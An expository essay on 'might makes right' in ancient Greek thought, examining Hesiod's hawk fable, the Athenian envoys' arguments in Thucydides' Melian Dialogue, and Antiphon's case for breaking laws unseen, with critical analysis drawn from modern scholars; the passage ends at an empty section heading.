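# Might makes right in Thucydides and Plato: the Athenians at Melos, Callicles and Thrasymachus

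## Justice, nature and convention in fifth-century Greece

"Might makes right" is the doctrine that strength alone gives a right to rule, so that the strong do no wrong when they take what the weak have. Its best-known early statements, or passages often read as such, are in three Greek texts. Thucydides, in his history of the war between Athens and Sparta, has Athenian envoys tell the people of the small island of Melos that gods and men rule wherever they can. In Plato's *Gorgias*, an Athenian named Callicles argues that nature makes it just for superior people to have more than inferior ones. In the first book of Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus, a teacher of rhetoric, says that justice is nothing but the advantage of the stronger. Plato has the philosopher Socrates argue against both men.

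Historians know more about some of these speakers than others. Thucydides does not name his envoys, whose visit he dates to 416 BC. Thrasymachus was certainly a real person, from Chalcedon, a Greek colony in Bithynia. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thrasymachus (fl. 427 B.C.E.)* dates his career from a play of 427 BC in which the comic poet Aristophanes made fun of him, and from one of his own fragments, which mentions a king who ruled Macedonia from 413 to 399. It is unclear whether he held the views that Plato gives him. Callicles appears nowhere outside the *Gorgias*. The classicist E. R. Dodds thought it unlikely, given Plato's habits, that Plato invented him, but Bett (2023), in *Nature and Norms*, allows that he may be fictional. Plato (c. 427–347 BC) wrote both dialogues in the fourth century, the *Gorgias* almost certainly first, and set them in the lifetime of Socrates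 (469–399 BC). All the speeches, including the envoys', are literary compositions rather than transcripts.

Philosophers often group Callicles and Thrasymachus together as "immoralists". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Callicles and Thrasymachus* defines an immoralist as someone who demands a good reason to be just and denies that there is one. The view of justice that such a person rejected goes back to about three centuries before Plato.

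### Hesiod on justice

The Greek word for the virtue of justice is *dikaiosunê*, and the standard account of what it required came from Hesiod's *Works and Days*, a poem of about 700 BC. Hesiod addresses it to his brother Perses, with whom he has a legal dispute, and at times to the local lords who judge such disputes and take bribes. He never defines justice, but he denounces bribery, perjury, oath-breaking, theft, fraud and crooked verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that *nomos*, which means both law and custom, forbids all of these, and that people usually commit them out of *pleonexia*, the desire to have more than one has, or more than one's share. The just man therefore keeps the law and does not try to take more than his share. Aristotle still built his treatment of justice on those two ideas some 350 years later.

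Hesiod also says that Zeus gave justice to human beings, and that it is by far the best thing they have. Zeus laid down that fish, beasts and birds should eat one another, because they have no justice among them. He rewards a city whose lords give straight verdicts with peace, full harvests, oaks that carry acorns and bees, and sheep heavy with wool. He punishes violent people with famine, plague, lost armies and sunken ships, and often a whole city suffers for one bad man. Thirty thousand spirits, clothed in mist, wander the earth to watch what people do.

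Anderson (2024), in *Just Prospering?*, reduces this to five theses, which he calls the traditional view: the gods gave justice to humanity; they reward the just and punish the unjust; justice therefore benefits the just person; the benefits are external goods, such as wealth, children and reputation; and so, all things considered, it is prudent to be just. The poem ends by calling the person who follows its advice *eudaimôn*, the adjective from *eudaimonia*, which translators usually render as "happiness". The Greek word describes a successful life as a whole, not a passing feeling, and Anderson prefers "prospering" because to the early Greeks it also implied wealth.

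This scheme depends almost entirely on the second thesis, and Hesiod knew it. He writes that if the more unjust man is going to come off better, he would not want himself or his son to be just, because being just would then be a bad thing. He adds that he does not expect Zeus to let this happen. Anderson sees Hesiod's conditional concession as the opening that later critics would use.

Some sixty lines earlier, Hesiod tells a fable about a hawk carrying a nightingale in his talons. When she cries out, the hawk replies that someone far stronger is holding her, that she will go wherever he takes her, and that he will eat her or let her go as he pleases. He adds that "He is a fool who tries to withstand the stronger", because he loses and suffers pain as well as shame. Immediately afterwards, Hesiod tells Perses to listen to justice, because justice beats violence in the end.

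The fable seems to teach the opposite, and scholars have never agreed on why Hesiod included it. Hubbard (1995), in *Hesiod's Fable of the Hawk and the Nightingale Reconsidered*, reviews the older interpretations. In the oldest, the hawk is the corrupt lords, the nightingale is Hesiod, and the fable describes the world as it is, but this reading leaves the passage barely coherent. Others think the fable shows how animals behave and humans should not. That fits the later lines about Zeus's law, though a listener would have had to wait a long time for the point. Still others identify the hawk with Zeus and the nightingale with the lords, but the hawk calls his victim a singer, which suits a poet much better than a lord. Hubbard himself proposes that the nightingale is Perses, who has presumed to deal with powerful men as if he were their equal. Currie, in *Hesiod's fable of 'The hawk and the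 nightingale' (Op. 202–212)*, suspects that Hesiod left out a second part in which the hawk was justly punished.

The dispute is hard to settle, but in any case the hawk never calls himself just. He says what his strength allows him to do, and he calls resistance stupid.

### Virtue as the power to succeed

Homer was the Greeks' other great teacher, and his heroes excel in a different quality, *aretê*, which translators render as "virtue" or "excellence". In the *Iliad* and the *Odyssey* it means whatever enables a man, typically a noble warrior, to perform his role well, above all courage and practical intelligence. When Hector's wife Andromache begs him to hold back from the fighting, he answers that he has learned to be one of the best and to fight in Troy's first ranks, for his father's honour and his own. *Appendix 3. The Heroic Self* connects these lines with a distinction that the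 classicist Arthur Adkins drew in 1960 between competitive values, such as courage and success, and cooperative ones, such as fairness. Adkins thought that competitive values dominated in Homer. His critics reply that Homeric society has plenty of cooperative values as well, and Hector himself is fighting for his city. Even so, being skilled at winning does not in itself require a man to take only his fair share.

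The two ideals can coexist until someone has to choose between them, as a judge must when his friend is guilty. In Plato's *Meno*, a young aristocrat defines a man's virtue as the political skill to help his friends and harm his enemies while coming to no harm himself. By that definition the judge should acquit his friend, although Hesiod requires a straight verdict. The same conflict appears at the opening of the *Republic*. Old Cephalus accepts that justice is telling the truth and returning what one owes. His son Polemarchus, who thinks he is defending that account, changes it into helping friends and harming enemies, and neither of them notices the change.

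Athenian democracy gave people a new way to pursue the older ideal of *aretê*. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)*, people in the later fifth century increasingly understood *aretê* as the ability to sway their fellow citizens by speaking. Young men could pay to learn this skill.

### The sophists, and law against nature

The sophists taught it. *Sophistês* had once meant any sage or expert, but during the fifth century it came to mean a travelling professional who taught public speaking and the successful conduct of life for a fee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011) connects their rise with the growing wealth of the Greek cities, the demand for success in assemblies and lawcourts, and a new readiness to question morality and religion. Protagoras (c. 490–420 BC) claimed to be the first to call himself a sophist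 openly. Gorgias (c. 485–380 BC) gave his name to Plato's dialogue. Hippias, Prodicus and Thrasymachus were also sophists, and many lists include Antiphon. They had no organisation or common creed, and nearly everything they wrote is lost, so much of the evidence comes from Plato, who was anxious to show that Socrates was not one of them. Callicles was not a sophist either, and Plato portrays him as despising them.

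Many of these men did use one pair of terms, *phusis* and *nomos*. *Phusis*, "nature", comes from a verb for growing and covers what holds whatever people decide or believe, while *nomos* covers what holds because people have laid it down or accepted it. For a long time nobody drew this opposition, though it looks obvious now. In Hesiod *nomos* comes from Zeus, and the philosopher Heraclitus, writing around 500 BC, thought that one divine law nourishes all the human ones. A law of that sort is beyond human control. Bett points out that *nomos* could become the opposite of nature only after people had come to regard it as their own work.

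Two interests of the period made that thought easier. One was the variety of customs. The historian Herodotus relates that the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks how much money they would want to adopt the burial practices of certain Indians, and then asked the Indians the reverse. Both groups refused any sum. The other interest was the origin of civilisation, with stories of early humans who slowly acquired crafts, cities and laws. In Bett's view, neither interest was enough by itself. Herodotus concludes from the burial story that *nomos* is king of all and that only a madman would mock it, which is nearly the reverse of what a modern reader expects. The first thinker recorded as drawing the contrast is Archelaus, who was probably active around 450 BC and whom several ancient sources make a teacher of Socrates. He held that the just and the shameful exist by *nomos* and not by *phusis*.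 Bett suggests that the study of religion as a human practice contributed more to this contrast than historians have recognised, since anyone who thinks that people invented their gods will find it hard to believe that the gods wrote their laws.

The contrast between law (*nomos*) and nature (*phusis*) does not commit anyone to preferring nature, and Greeks who appealed to nature against law reached different conclusions. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Protagoras argues that all human beings have a capacity for justice and shame, without which no city could survive, and that law and upbringing develop it. On his view, law completes nature. In the same dialogue, Hippias calls law a tyrant that forces people against nature, because it separates men who are naturally kin. Antiphon thought that a man does best for himself by obeying the law only in front of witnesses. Callicles argues from nature that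 the strong should rule, while Thrasymachus never uses the contrast at all.

### Gods who do not punish

Hesiod's argument for justice also depended on gods who watch what people do, and some educated Greeks had stopped relying on such gods. Towards the end of the sixth century, Xenophanes had already complained that Homer and Hesiod portrayed the gods as thieves, adulterers and liars, which would make them poor judges of anyone else. Natural philosophers were giving the gods a smaller and smaller role in explaining the world. Protagoras wrote that he could not know whether the gods exist. Prodicus held that early people had come to treat as gods whatever benefited their lives.

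A fragment of verse from the later fifth century, which some ancient writers attributed to Critias and others to Euripides, goes further. Its speaker says that human life was once lawless and beastly. Then people made laws, which stopped open violence but not secret crimes. So some clever man invented the fear of the gods, to make wrongdoers afraid even when nobody was watching. This reverses Hesiod's order of events, since human beings make the laws first and then need gods to back them up.

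In one surviving fragment, the historical Thrasymachus says that the gods do not see human affairs, since they have overlooked justice, the greatest of human goods. Scholars disagree about whether the man who wrote this could also have held the views Plato gives him. The lines sound more like a complaint than a sneer, and a disappointed believer in justice may well become cynical about it, but we cannot settle the question from a single fragment.

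Most Greeks went on expecting the gods to punish injustice, as Anderson shows from tragedy, history and philosophy. Those who did not had to face Hesiod's concession. Ancient authors asked whether justice is good for the just person and brings him *eudaimonia*; none seriously doubted that it is good for other people. Without Zeus, only human beings can reward justice and punish injustice. They miss a good deal, and they do not much frighten a man or a city with enough power. Anyone who still wanted to defend justice on Hesiod's terms had to find a benefit in it that did not depend on the gods, preferably one that even a man whom nobody could catch or stop would receive.

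### Four different claims

An attack on justice along these lines can amount to any of four claims, which readers of the Greek texts easily run together.

- The descriptive claim is that the strong do in fact rule the weak wherever they can. A large city demands tribute from a small one, and gets it. People who detest empires can accept this as readily as those who run them.
- The normative claim is that it is right or just for the strong to rule the weak and have more. The small city then owes the tribute, and does wrong if it hides its silver.
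- The debunking claim is that talk of justice is a tool by which some people get others to serve them. A ruling party passes laws that suit itself, calls obedience to them just, and lives off the obedient.
- The prudential claim is that injustice pays the person or city able to get away with it. A guardian robs an orphan, nobody ever finds out, and he lives better than he would have done as an honest man.

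Strictly speaking, "might makes right" names only the normative claim, which the other claims do not entail. Someone can believe that robbing an orphan pays and still consider it unjust. Someone who thinks that all talk of justice is a trick has, if anything, less reason than most people to call the rule of the strong just. The descriptive claim implies the normative one only with a further premise, such as that whatever happens throughout nature is right. Hesiod had seen the strong eat the weak among birds and beasts, and inferred instead that animals have no justice.

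## The Athenians at Melos: ruling as a necessity of nature

In the summer of 416 BC, Athens sent an expedition to Melos, an island in the southern Aegean that the Spartans had colonised. In Rex Warner's translation, *The Melian Dialogue*, Thucydides counts thirty-eight ships and about 2,700 heavy infantry, with more than half of the infantry coming from Athens' allies. The Melians had refused to join the Athenian empire and stayed neutral until the Athenians ravaged their land. Before doing any more damage, the generals sent envoys to demand their surrender. The Melians could keep their territory if they agreed to pay tribute. They refused, and after a siege of some months the Athenians killed the men and enslaved the women and children.

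Thucydides presents the negotiation as a dialogue, a form he uses nowhere else in his history. The envoys spoke to a small audience because the Melian officials did not let them address the people.

### Justice off the agenda

The Athenian envoys begin by saying they will end the talks if the Melians want to discuss anything except how to save their city. They will not claim that Athens earned its empire by defeating Persia, or that Melos has wronged Athens, because they say both sides know that justice is in question only between equals in power. Otherwise, in Richard Crawley's translation of Thucydides' *The History of the Peloponnesian War*, "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must".

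Since the envoys let them speak only of interest, the Melians protest that it is in everyone's interest to preserve a common protection. People in danger should be able to appeal to what is fair and right, and even to gain something by arguments that are not quite sound. They say Athens needs this protection as much as anyone, because if it fell, it would suffer the heaviest vengeance. The envoys answer that the prospect does not trouble them. A defeated imperial city has less to fear from a rival power such as Sparta than from its own subjects, if they rise and overpower it, and Athens will take that risk.

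Several exchanges later, the Melians return to justice by appealing to the gods. The Athenian envoys have just warned them against hope, and against the prophecies and oracles to which desperate people turn. The Melians admit that Athenian power and fortune will be hard to fight. But they trust the gods not to let them come off worse because, in Henry Dale's translation of Thucydides' *History of the Peloponnesian War*, they are "standing up in a righteous cause against unjust opponents". This hope applies Hesiod's account of justice to a siege. For the strength they lack, the Melians rely on the Spartans, who they say must help their own colonists out of kinship and shame.

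### The argument about the gods

The Athenian envoys' reply fills chapter 105 of Thucydides' fifth book. In its central sentence, in C. F. Smith's 1919 translation, the envoys say they believe of the gods and know of men "that by a necessity of their nature wherever they have power they always rule". The argument runs as follows.

1. The gods, as we believe, and human beings, as we know, always rule wherever they have the power, by a necessity of their nature.
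2. We did not make this law, and we were not the first to act on it. We found it in force and shall leave it in force for all time.
3. You, or anyone else with our power, would do what we are doing.
4. So nothing that we demand or do departs from what people believe about the gods or want for themselves.
5. So we have no reason to fear that the gods will favour you over us.

The Melians had assumed that the gods side with the just. The envoys reply that the gods behave exactly as Athens does and so would have no quarrel with it. Their conclusion depends most on this claim, but they claim the least evidence for it, since they say only that they believe it. They do claim to know how human beings behave, but that knowledge does not show whom the gods will help.

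Even if the belief is true, the envoys' argument has a gap, because gods who rule wherever they can might still punish human beings for doing the same. Hesiod's Zeus took his throne by force, yet he starves and drowns the violent, and Hesiod evidently saw no difficulty in this. If the gods rule wherever they have power, they also rule Athens and can sink its fleet for any reason they like. This objection only partly undermines the envoys' conclusion, since they say only that they expect to be at no disadvantage, not that the gods will help them.

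The envoys deny responsibility for the law by adding that they did not make it. If the gods wanted to punish Athens for ruling, they would have to punish everyone who has ever held power. The envoys use the Greek word *nomos* for this law, even though they say that they did not lay it down. Robertson, in *Nomos y physis*, traces the earliest secure use of the word to Hesiod's line about animals eating one another. The envoys in effect extend the animals' law to men and gods, and they leave out Hesiod's contrast with human justice. They attribute the necessity behind their law to nature, but they do not quite say "law of nature", a phrase that Plato gives to Callicles.

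By claiming that the Melians would do the same, the envoys challenge their belief in their own righteousness, implying that they are just only because they are weak. The Melians have never had an empire to give up, so nobody can say what they would do with one, and the envoys may well be right. But the Melians' hopes did not depend on what they would do in other circumstances. They had attacked no one, Athens had attacked them, and Hesiod's gods punish people for what they actually do.

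Translators disagree about how to render the necessity. Crawley writes "a necessary law of their nature", which introduces the word "law" a sentence before it appears in the Greek. Dale has "an irresistible instinct", which makes the necessity psychological. The Greek is closer to "by a compelling nature", which could mean that the strong cannot avoid ruling or only that their nature pushes them hard towards it.

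### What Sparta will do

The envoys then turn to the Melians' other hope, that Sparta will help them. They say that the Spartans are very virtuous among themselves, but that in dealing with everyone else they are the most conspicuous example the envoys know of people who "consider what is agreeable to be honourable, and what is expedient just". The Melians reply that this is why they are confident. They argue that Sparta will help them out of self-interest, because its friends in Greece would stop trusting it if it betrayed its own colonists.

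The envoys answer in chapter 107 that interest goes with security, whereas pursuing justice and honour brings danger, which the Spartans are usually least willing to face. They offer this as a prediction about an ally, but it also shows that they use "just" to mean something other than "in one's interest", and that they think the two often conflict. Shortly before, they mocked the Spartans for confusing the two. If the envoys had thought it just for the strong to take what they could, they would have had no reason to mock, since on their own theory the Spartans would often be correct.

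The remark also contains a version of the prudential claim. If justice is dangerous and pursuing one's interest is safe, a city that wants to be safe will often do better to be unjust. Adkins wrote that the Greeks in general were too hard-headed to be just unless it visibly benefited them. Anderson considers this an exaggeration with a good deal of truth in it, and the envoys assume much the same when they predict what the Spartans will do.

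### A right, a refusal or an excuse

Readers have disagreed since antiquity about what the envoys mean to claim for Athens. Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek critic who taught rhetoric in Rome in the late first century BC, took them to be making a normative claim, that Athens had a right to rule. James (2024), in *Indicting the Athenians in the Melian dialogue*, quotes his paraphrase, in which justice under the law of nature is "to rule whomever one is able to conquer". Dionysius found the claim disgraceful and blamed Thucydides for writing it.

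Some of the wording supports him. People are normally supposed to obey a *nomos*, so calling the rule of the strong a law already makes it sound proper. When the envoys say that nothing they demand or do is out of the ordinary, the verb that Smith translates as "demand" is *dikaioumen*, which has the same root as the Greek words for "just" and "justice" and can mean "claim as our right". Dionysius was also a native speaker with a trained ear, and he heard a claim about justice in this passage.

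Dionysius was not a neutral reader, though. De Jonge explains in *Dionysius of Halicarnassus on Thucydides* that Dionysius thought historians should choose noble subjects and that Athens was the great model for Greek culture. He believed that Thucydides held a grudge against Athens for exiling him. His complaint about the Melian dialogue was largely about decorum, since he thought such words suited barbarian kings and not Athenians speaking to Greeks. A critic with that complaint has little reason to separate "we are entitled to do this" from "everyone does this", because both are shocking from an ambassador. His paraphrase adds a definition of justice that the envoys never give, and his conclusion depends on a premise they never state, that what happens by nature is right.

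Other readers think that the envoys were declining to discuss justice. Bosworth (2009), in *The Humanitarian Aspect of the Melian Dialogue*, points out that the Athenian assembly had already voted for the expedition and given the generals, Cleomedes and Teisias, their orders. The generals would have remembered that the people had exiled or fined colleagues for a presumed failure in Sicily, and had censured others for negotiating a settlement at Potidaea without asking. They could not easily return and report that the mission was unjust. Thomas Hobbes made the same point in 1629 in reply to Dionysius, writing that the generals had no business debating whether to carry out their orders, only whether to do so by fair means or foul. Bosworth concludes that the morality of the attack was irrelevant to the discussion, and that the envoys' bluntness was humane because it was meant to frighten the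 Melian oligarchs into saving their people from a siege.

This explains the opening of the dialogue well. It explains chapter 105 less well, because by then the Melians have brought justice back into the discussion, and the envoys answer the point rather than ruling it out of order. James adds that the envoys never plead that their orders bind them. They say "we" throughout, about the defeat of Persia sixty years earlier as well as the present attack, as if they and the Athenian people were one person with one policy. He also cites the historian Simon Hornblower's summary of their position, that might excludes right, and observes that this is itself an ethical position, since telling the weak that they may not appeal to justice means taking a view about when justice applies.

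James himself sees in chapter 105 a denial of responsibility. He compares the envoys to a kidnapper in an example by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. The kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, that this child will not come home unless the parents pay him, and that they should therefore pay him. A friend of the family could offer that argument in good faith, but the kidnapper cannot, because he makes the second premise true himself and talks about his own intention as if it were outside his control. James finds the same pattern in the vocabulary of the dialogue. By his count, the envoys refer seven times to the Melians deliberating. They also tell the Melians that they have a choice, but they never use such words about Athens.

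Athenians had heard excuses of this kind before. In Aristophanes' comedy *Clouds*, first staged in 423 BC, the Unjust Argument coaches a young man in what to say if he is ever caught in adultery. He should appeal to the necessities of nature and say that he has done no wrong, since even Zeus gives in to love and women, and a mortal cannot be stronger than a god. The envoys at Melos also plead nature and cite the gods as a precedent. James reports that the scholars Fisher and Hoekstra think an Athenian audience, knowing jokes like this one, would easily have recognised the envoys' appeal to necessity as a self-serving excuse.

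Of the three readings, the one that treats the envoys' argument as an excuse fits chapter 105 best. The envoys are explaining why the gods will not be angry with them. For that they need only show that nobody in their position could have acted otherwise, not that they are in the right. One difficulty is that people who make excuses usually concede that something bad has happened, and the envoys sound untroubled. They may have seen nothing to apologise for, but that would not show that they had a theory of why they were entitled to what they took.

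### Why an excuse is not a right

Suppose a storm drives a ship onto a beach, where its keel crushes a fisherman's boat. No reasonable person blames the crew. But the crew do not come to own the beach, and the fisherman does them no wrong if he pushes them off it. Necessity removes blame from the person who acts under it but does not oblige anyone else to put up with the result.

A right puts others under an obligation. If Athens had a right to rule Melos, the Melians would wrong Athens by closing their gates, and the Spartans would wrong it by sending help. If nature merely compelled Athens to attack, the Melians could treat the fleet as they would a flood and do all they could to keep it out. The envoys never suggest that resistance would wrong Athens, though they do criticise it. Towards the end they warn the Melians that men who chase honour against the odds bring a worse shame on themselves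 by their own folly. James is right that this is ethical advice, since it tells the Melians what to value as well as how to get it, but it is still advice about their own good, like the hawk's advice to the nightingale in Hesiod.

The envoys also apply this necessity only to the strong, and treat the weak as free to choose between surrender and death. They give no reason why human nature should compel only one side. If it drives people with power to rule, it might equally drive people to fight for a freedom they have always had.

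### The same thought from other speakers

The Sicilian statesman Hermocrates of Syracuse, a determined enemy of Athens, had put both halves of that thought together eight years earlier. In 424 BC he was urging the quarrelling Greek cities of Sicily to make peace before the Athenians took advantage of them. In a passage from Thucydides' fourth book that Robertson quotes in Greek, he says it is natural for human beings always to rule those who give way and to guard against those who attack. He adds that he can readily pardon the Athenians for their ambitions, and that he blames those who are too ready to obey. His verb for what the Athenians are doing comes from the same root as *pleonexia*. Hermocrates accepts the descriptive claim in full, but he treats it as grounds for pardon, which nobody offers to a man who is merely exercising his rights. He also concludes that Sicily should resist.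 Someone who believed in the envoys' law could have given the Melians the same advice, at least if they had had enough ships.

Athenian speakers had defended the empire in similar terms at Sparta in 432 BC, just before the war. In Thucydides' first book, they say that they have done nothing strange or contrary to human ways. They say they accepted an empire that other cities offered and would not give it up, because three of the strongest motives overcame them: honour, fear and interest. They argue that they were not the first to act like this, since it has always been the rule that the stronger keeps down the weaker, and that the Spartans would have done the same in their place. Crane (1998), in *Thucydides and the Ancient Simplicity*, quotes the historian Jacqueline de Romilly's judgement that the speech admits the uglier side of Athenian rule and excuses it only by the needs of any empire.

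However, these speakers also say that people who follow human nature in ruling others deserve praise if they are more just than their power obliges them to be. They claim this praise for Athens because it goes to law with its allies when it could simply use force, and gets a reputation for litigiousness in return. They also maintain that Athens deserves its empire for its services against Persia, but the envoys at Melos drop both claims.

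The praise makes sense only if Athens had some choice. Its rule may have been inevitable by nature, but the Athenians could evidently still choose how to rule, and the speakers want credit for what they chose. They also judge that conduct by the ordinary standard of justice, under which the strong should take less than they could. If justice were simply the rule of the stronger, no one could be more just than their power required.

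The Athenian argument becomes more abstract between 432 and 416. The speakers at Sparta name motives, which people sometimes resist, while the envoys at Melos describe ruling as a necessity that applies to the gods as well as to human beings.

Philosophers and sophists said similar things outside politics. One sentence attributed to Democritus, the atomist philosopher and a contemporary of Socrates, reads in full: "Rule belongs by nature to the stronger." "Belongs" suggests a right more strongly than anything the envoys say. But the Greek adjective for "stronger", *kreissôn*, can also mean "better", and the sentence survives without its context. Democritus was probably not recommending conquest. In another fragment he praises powerful men who lend to the poor and help them, because this produces concord among citizens.

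Gorgias used the principle in a display speech defending Helen, whom Greeks blamed for the Trojan War. He argues that it is natural for the weaker to follow the stronger, not to hinder it. A god is stronger than a human being in force, wisdom and everything else, he says, so nobody should blame Helen if a god sent her to Troy. Here the law of the stronger excuses the weaker party, who could not resist. Gorgias next considers the possibility that a man carried Helen off by force, and he says that such a man is unjust and deserves punishment. Melos was in Helen's position, but the Athenian envoys claimed the excuse for the side that used force.

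### Could Athens have sailed home?

The excuse works only if the necessity is real, and there is a good deal of evidence that Athens had an alternative. In 426 BC the general Nicias landed on Melos with 2,000 heavy infantry, ravaged the land, failed to bring the Melians to terms and left. The envoys could reply that Athens did not then have the power to take the island, but they risk making their law true by definition if they count a city as having power over another only when it goes on to rule it. They could also reply that taking the island would have meant greater losses than it was worth, but this admits that the strong weigh the losses and sometimes decide not to rule. Nothing in nature then prevents them from counting the deaths of the Melians among those losses.

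The envoys argue like people who have a choice. When the Melians ask whether Athens would accept them as neutral friends, the envoys answer that Athens' subjects would take such a friendship as a sign of weakness, and that conquering Melos will make the empire safer as well as larger. They do not say that nature forbids the friendship, and a city under compulsion would not need to give reasons for its policy.

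The generals were constrained, as Bosworth points out, but by a vote of citizens who could have voted differently. In 427 BC the assembly condemned the people of Mytilene, a rebellious ally, then reconsidered and spared most of them. That debate was about punishment, and Athens kept its hold on Mytilene throughout, so the case shows that the Athenians could reconsider how to use their power over others, but not that they could give it up.

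A weaker kind of necessity is more plausible. Honour, fear and interest put strong pressure on anyone who rules an empire, and Athens, whose own leaders compared its empire to a tyranny, could not easily risk looking weak. Pressure sometimes excuses wrongdoing. Aristotle, a century later, allowed pardon to a man who does wrong under a strain that human nature cannot bear, but the wish for another island's tribute is hardly such a strain. Fear of revolt comes closer, and it is the envoys' main reason for refusing to leave Melos neutral, but by 416 BC Athens had led its alliance for some sixty years with Melos outside it.

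## Two sophists on breaking the law: Antiphon and the man of adamant

The envoys at Melos appealed to nature on behalf of a city with a powerful fleet. Antiphon, a sophist who wrote towards the end of the fifth century BC, made an appeal to nature that works just as well for an ordinary person, provided that nobody is watching. It appears in his treatise *On Truth*, which was lost for most of two thousand years, until scholars recognised pieces of it among papyri from Oxyrhynchus in Egypt. Editors group the pieces as fragment B44, and Ostwald (1990), in *Nomos and Phusis in Antiphon's Peri Alêtheias*, translates all of them, including one first published in 1984. Historians still disagree about whether this Antiphon was also the politician who, according to Thucydides, organised the oligarchic coup of 411 BC in Athens.

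### Justice in front of witnesses

Antiphon defines justice as not breaking the rules of the city where one is a citizen. His word for the rules, *nomima*, covers customs as well as statutes. He adds that a person will benefit most from justice if he gives weight to the laws in front of witnesses and to the demands of nature when he is alone.

Antiphon argues that breaking a law and violating nature have different consequences. People establish laws by agreement, but they are born with the demands of nature. Someone who breaks a law therefore suffers shame and punishment only if the other parties to the agreement find out. Someone who tries to violate what is natural suffers the same harm whether nobody or everybody sees him. In Ostwald's translation, such a person "is not harmed through opinion but through truth".

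Suppose that a villager steals a goat at night. If his neighbours find out, they fine him and despise him. If they never find out, nothing happens to him, because the whole penalty consists of what other people think and do. But a villager who stops eating will starve whether or not anyone sees him, and whatever his neighbours think. Antiphon never mentions a god who might see the thief. Anderson takes this silence as a rejection of divine punishment, since Antiphon says without qualification that an undetected offender goes free.

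So far, Antiphon has shown only that breaking the law in secret need not harm the offender. To show that it can benefit him, he adds that most of what the law calls just is hostile to nature. People have made laws for the eyes, ears, tongue, hands, feet and even the mind, setting out, for example, what the eyes must and must not see and what the mind must desire. What these laws forbid is no less natural than what they command. His examples of people who behave well by conventional standards are those who defend themselves but never strike first, those who are good to parents who treated them badly, and those who let an opponent swear an oath in a dispute without swearing one themselves. He says they all suffer more pain than they need to or enjoy less pleasure than they could.

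This step is weaker than the first. A villager who leaves his neighbour's goat alone does not violate nature as a starving villager does, because his body does not fail. Antiphon can still say that life and pleasure are good for us by nature and that needless honesty deprives us of some of each. But that loss is not inescapable, as the harm from starvation is. It varies from law to law, and for some laws it is probably close to nothing. Antiphon seems to have seen this, since he says that most, not all, just things are hostile to nature. Anderson accordingly reads him as recommending caution. Secret crimes sometimes come to light later, so a prudent person will often keep the law even when alone.

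### Courts that arrive too late

An obvious objection is that the laws bind everyone, so I lose something by not stealing my neighbour's goat but gain more from his not stealing mine. Antiphon anticipates this. He concedes that obedience would be worth something if the laws protected those who submit to them and penalised those who do not, but he thinks they do neither. The law does not stop the attacker from striking or the victim from suffering. Afterwards, the victim has to persuade a court that he suffered at all, and the attacker has just as good a chance of persuading it that he did nothing.

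Anderson points out that this is nearly the reverse of Hesiod's concession. Hesiod trusted Zeus to make people better off for being just, whereas Antiphon sees no sign that the law does so.

Antiphon's complaint about the courts proves less than he wants. Courts that often fail may still deter many thieves, and someone who breaks the law in secret depends on that as much as anyone, because he has property of his own. But Antiphon does not need the complaint. He could grant that the laws are useful to everybody and point out that one undiscovered theft will not make them any less useful to the thief. That argument would hold even if the courts were better, as long as some thefts went undiscovered.

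In another papyrus fragment, Antiphon argues that the ordinary rules of justice contradict one another. People think it just to testify truthfully and also to wrong nobody who has not wronged them. But a truthful witness may cause a defendant who never harmed him to lose his property or his life. The witness suffers too, because he has made an enemy he must guard against for the rest of his life. Antiphon concludes that the two principles cannot both be just. He applies the same argument to judges and arbitrators, since any verdict that helps one party hurts the other. A defender of convention could reply that a fair conviction harms a guilty man without wronging him. That distinction is reasonable, but it presupposes some standard of what counts as a wrong, and the only standard Antiphon has allowed is the city's rules, which he is attacking.

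### An argument for anybody

Antiphon does not divide people into those who have power and those who do not, as the envoys at Melos did. In one of the papyrus fragments he says that Greeks and barbarians are by nature equipped alike in every respect. All human beings breathe through the mouth and nostrils, laugh when they are glad, weep when they are in pain, work with their hands and walk on their feet. His lawbreaker needs to be alone, but he does not need any special strength, courage or intelligence.

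For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places Antiphon closest to Glaucon, Plato's brother, who in the *Republic* imagines a ring that makes its wearer invisible. Antiphon makes the prudential claim but not the normative one. He could hardly make the normative claim, because by his definition a man who secretly breaks his city's rules is unjust, however much he gains. A few scholars have tried to find a higher, natural justice behind his criticism of ordinary justice, but Anderson replies that nothing in the fragments supports this.

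Scholars also dispute whether Antiphon recommends secret lawbreaking or only describes its advantages. Anderson quotes Jonathan Barnes's view that he wrote *On Truth* "as a statement of fact and not as a suggestion for action". The grammar supports Barnes, since Antiphon says what would benefit a person and gives no orders. But Anderson finds it churlish to demand an explicit recommendation when Antiphon explains at length why breaking the law is good for people, and his readers want what is good for them.

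Anderson seems right about how most Greek readers would have taken the passage. But someone who shows that the courts fail honest people might also want better courts, and what survives of *On Truth* does not rule that out. Ostwald suspects a more partisan motive, and thinks Antiphon's picture of law as fetters reflects the resentment that wealthy Athenians who held high office felt towards the democracy. From the 420s onwards, any citizen could accuse them at the end of their term, and they could lose their money, their homes or their lives. If Ostwald is right, Antiphon was attacking the law of Athens more than law in general, though what he says about witnesses applies to any law whose enforcers can ignore offences.

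### A witness who is always there

The Sisyphus fragment, named after the mythical trickster who probably spoke its verses on stage, begins from the same weakness in law. In its story, secret crimes were so common that society remained in chaos even after it had laws, so a clever man invented the fear of the gods. His god hears everything mortals say, sees everything they do and notices even what they plan in silence. Antiphon recommends following nature when there are no witnesses, but someone who believes in such a god thinks he always has one.

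The remedy works only on believers, but the speaker has just told a theatre audience that it is a lie, and it is unclear how he wants them to respond. Anderson reports that Charles Kahn considered the verses an extreme example of moral cynicism, an invitation to do as one likes since the gods are an invention. Patrick O'Sullivan and Klaus Hoffmann read them as praise of law and of useful fictions, because the speaker calls the inventor wise and his teaching the sweetest of lessons, and credits him with ending lawlessness.

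Anderson thinks both sides are partly right. The speaker plainly values an orderly society, but his story allows for a few people who know the truth, keep it to themselves, and profit from secret crimes while their neighbours stay honest out of fear. Anderson admits that the speaker never says this. Whatever the poet intended, secret crime would work only for a few, because if everyone learned the truth, they would return to the chaos that the gods were supposed to end.

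### Law as something natural

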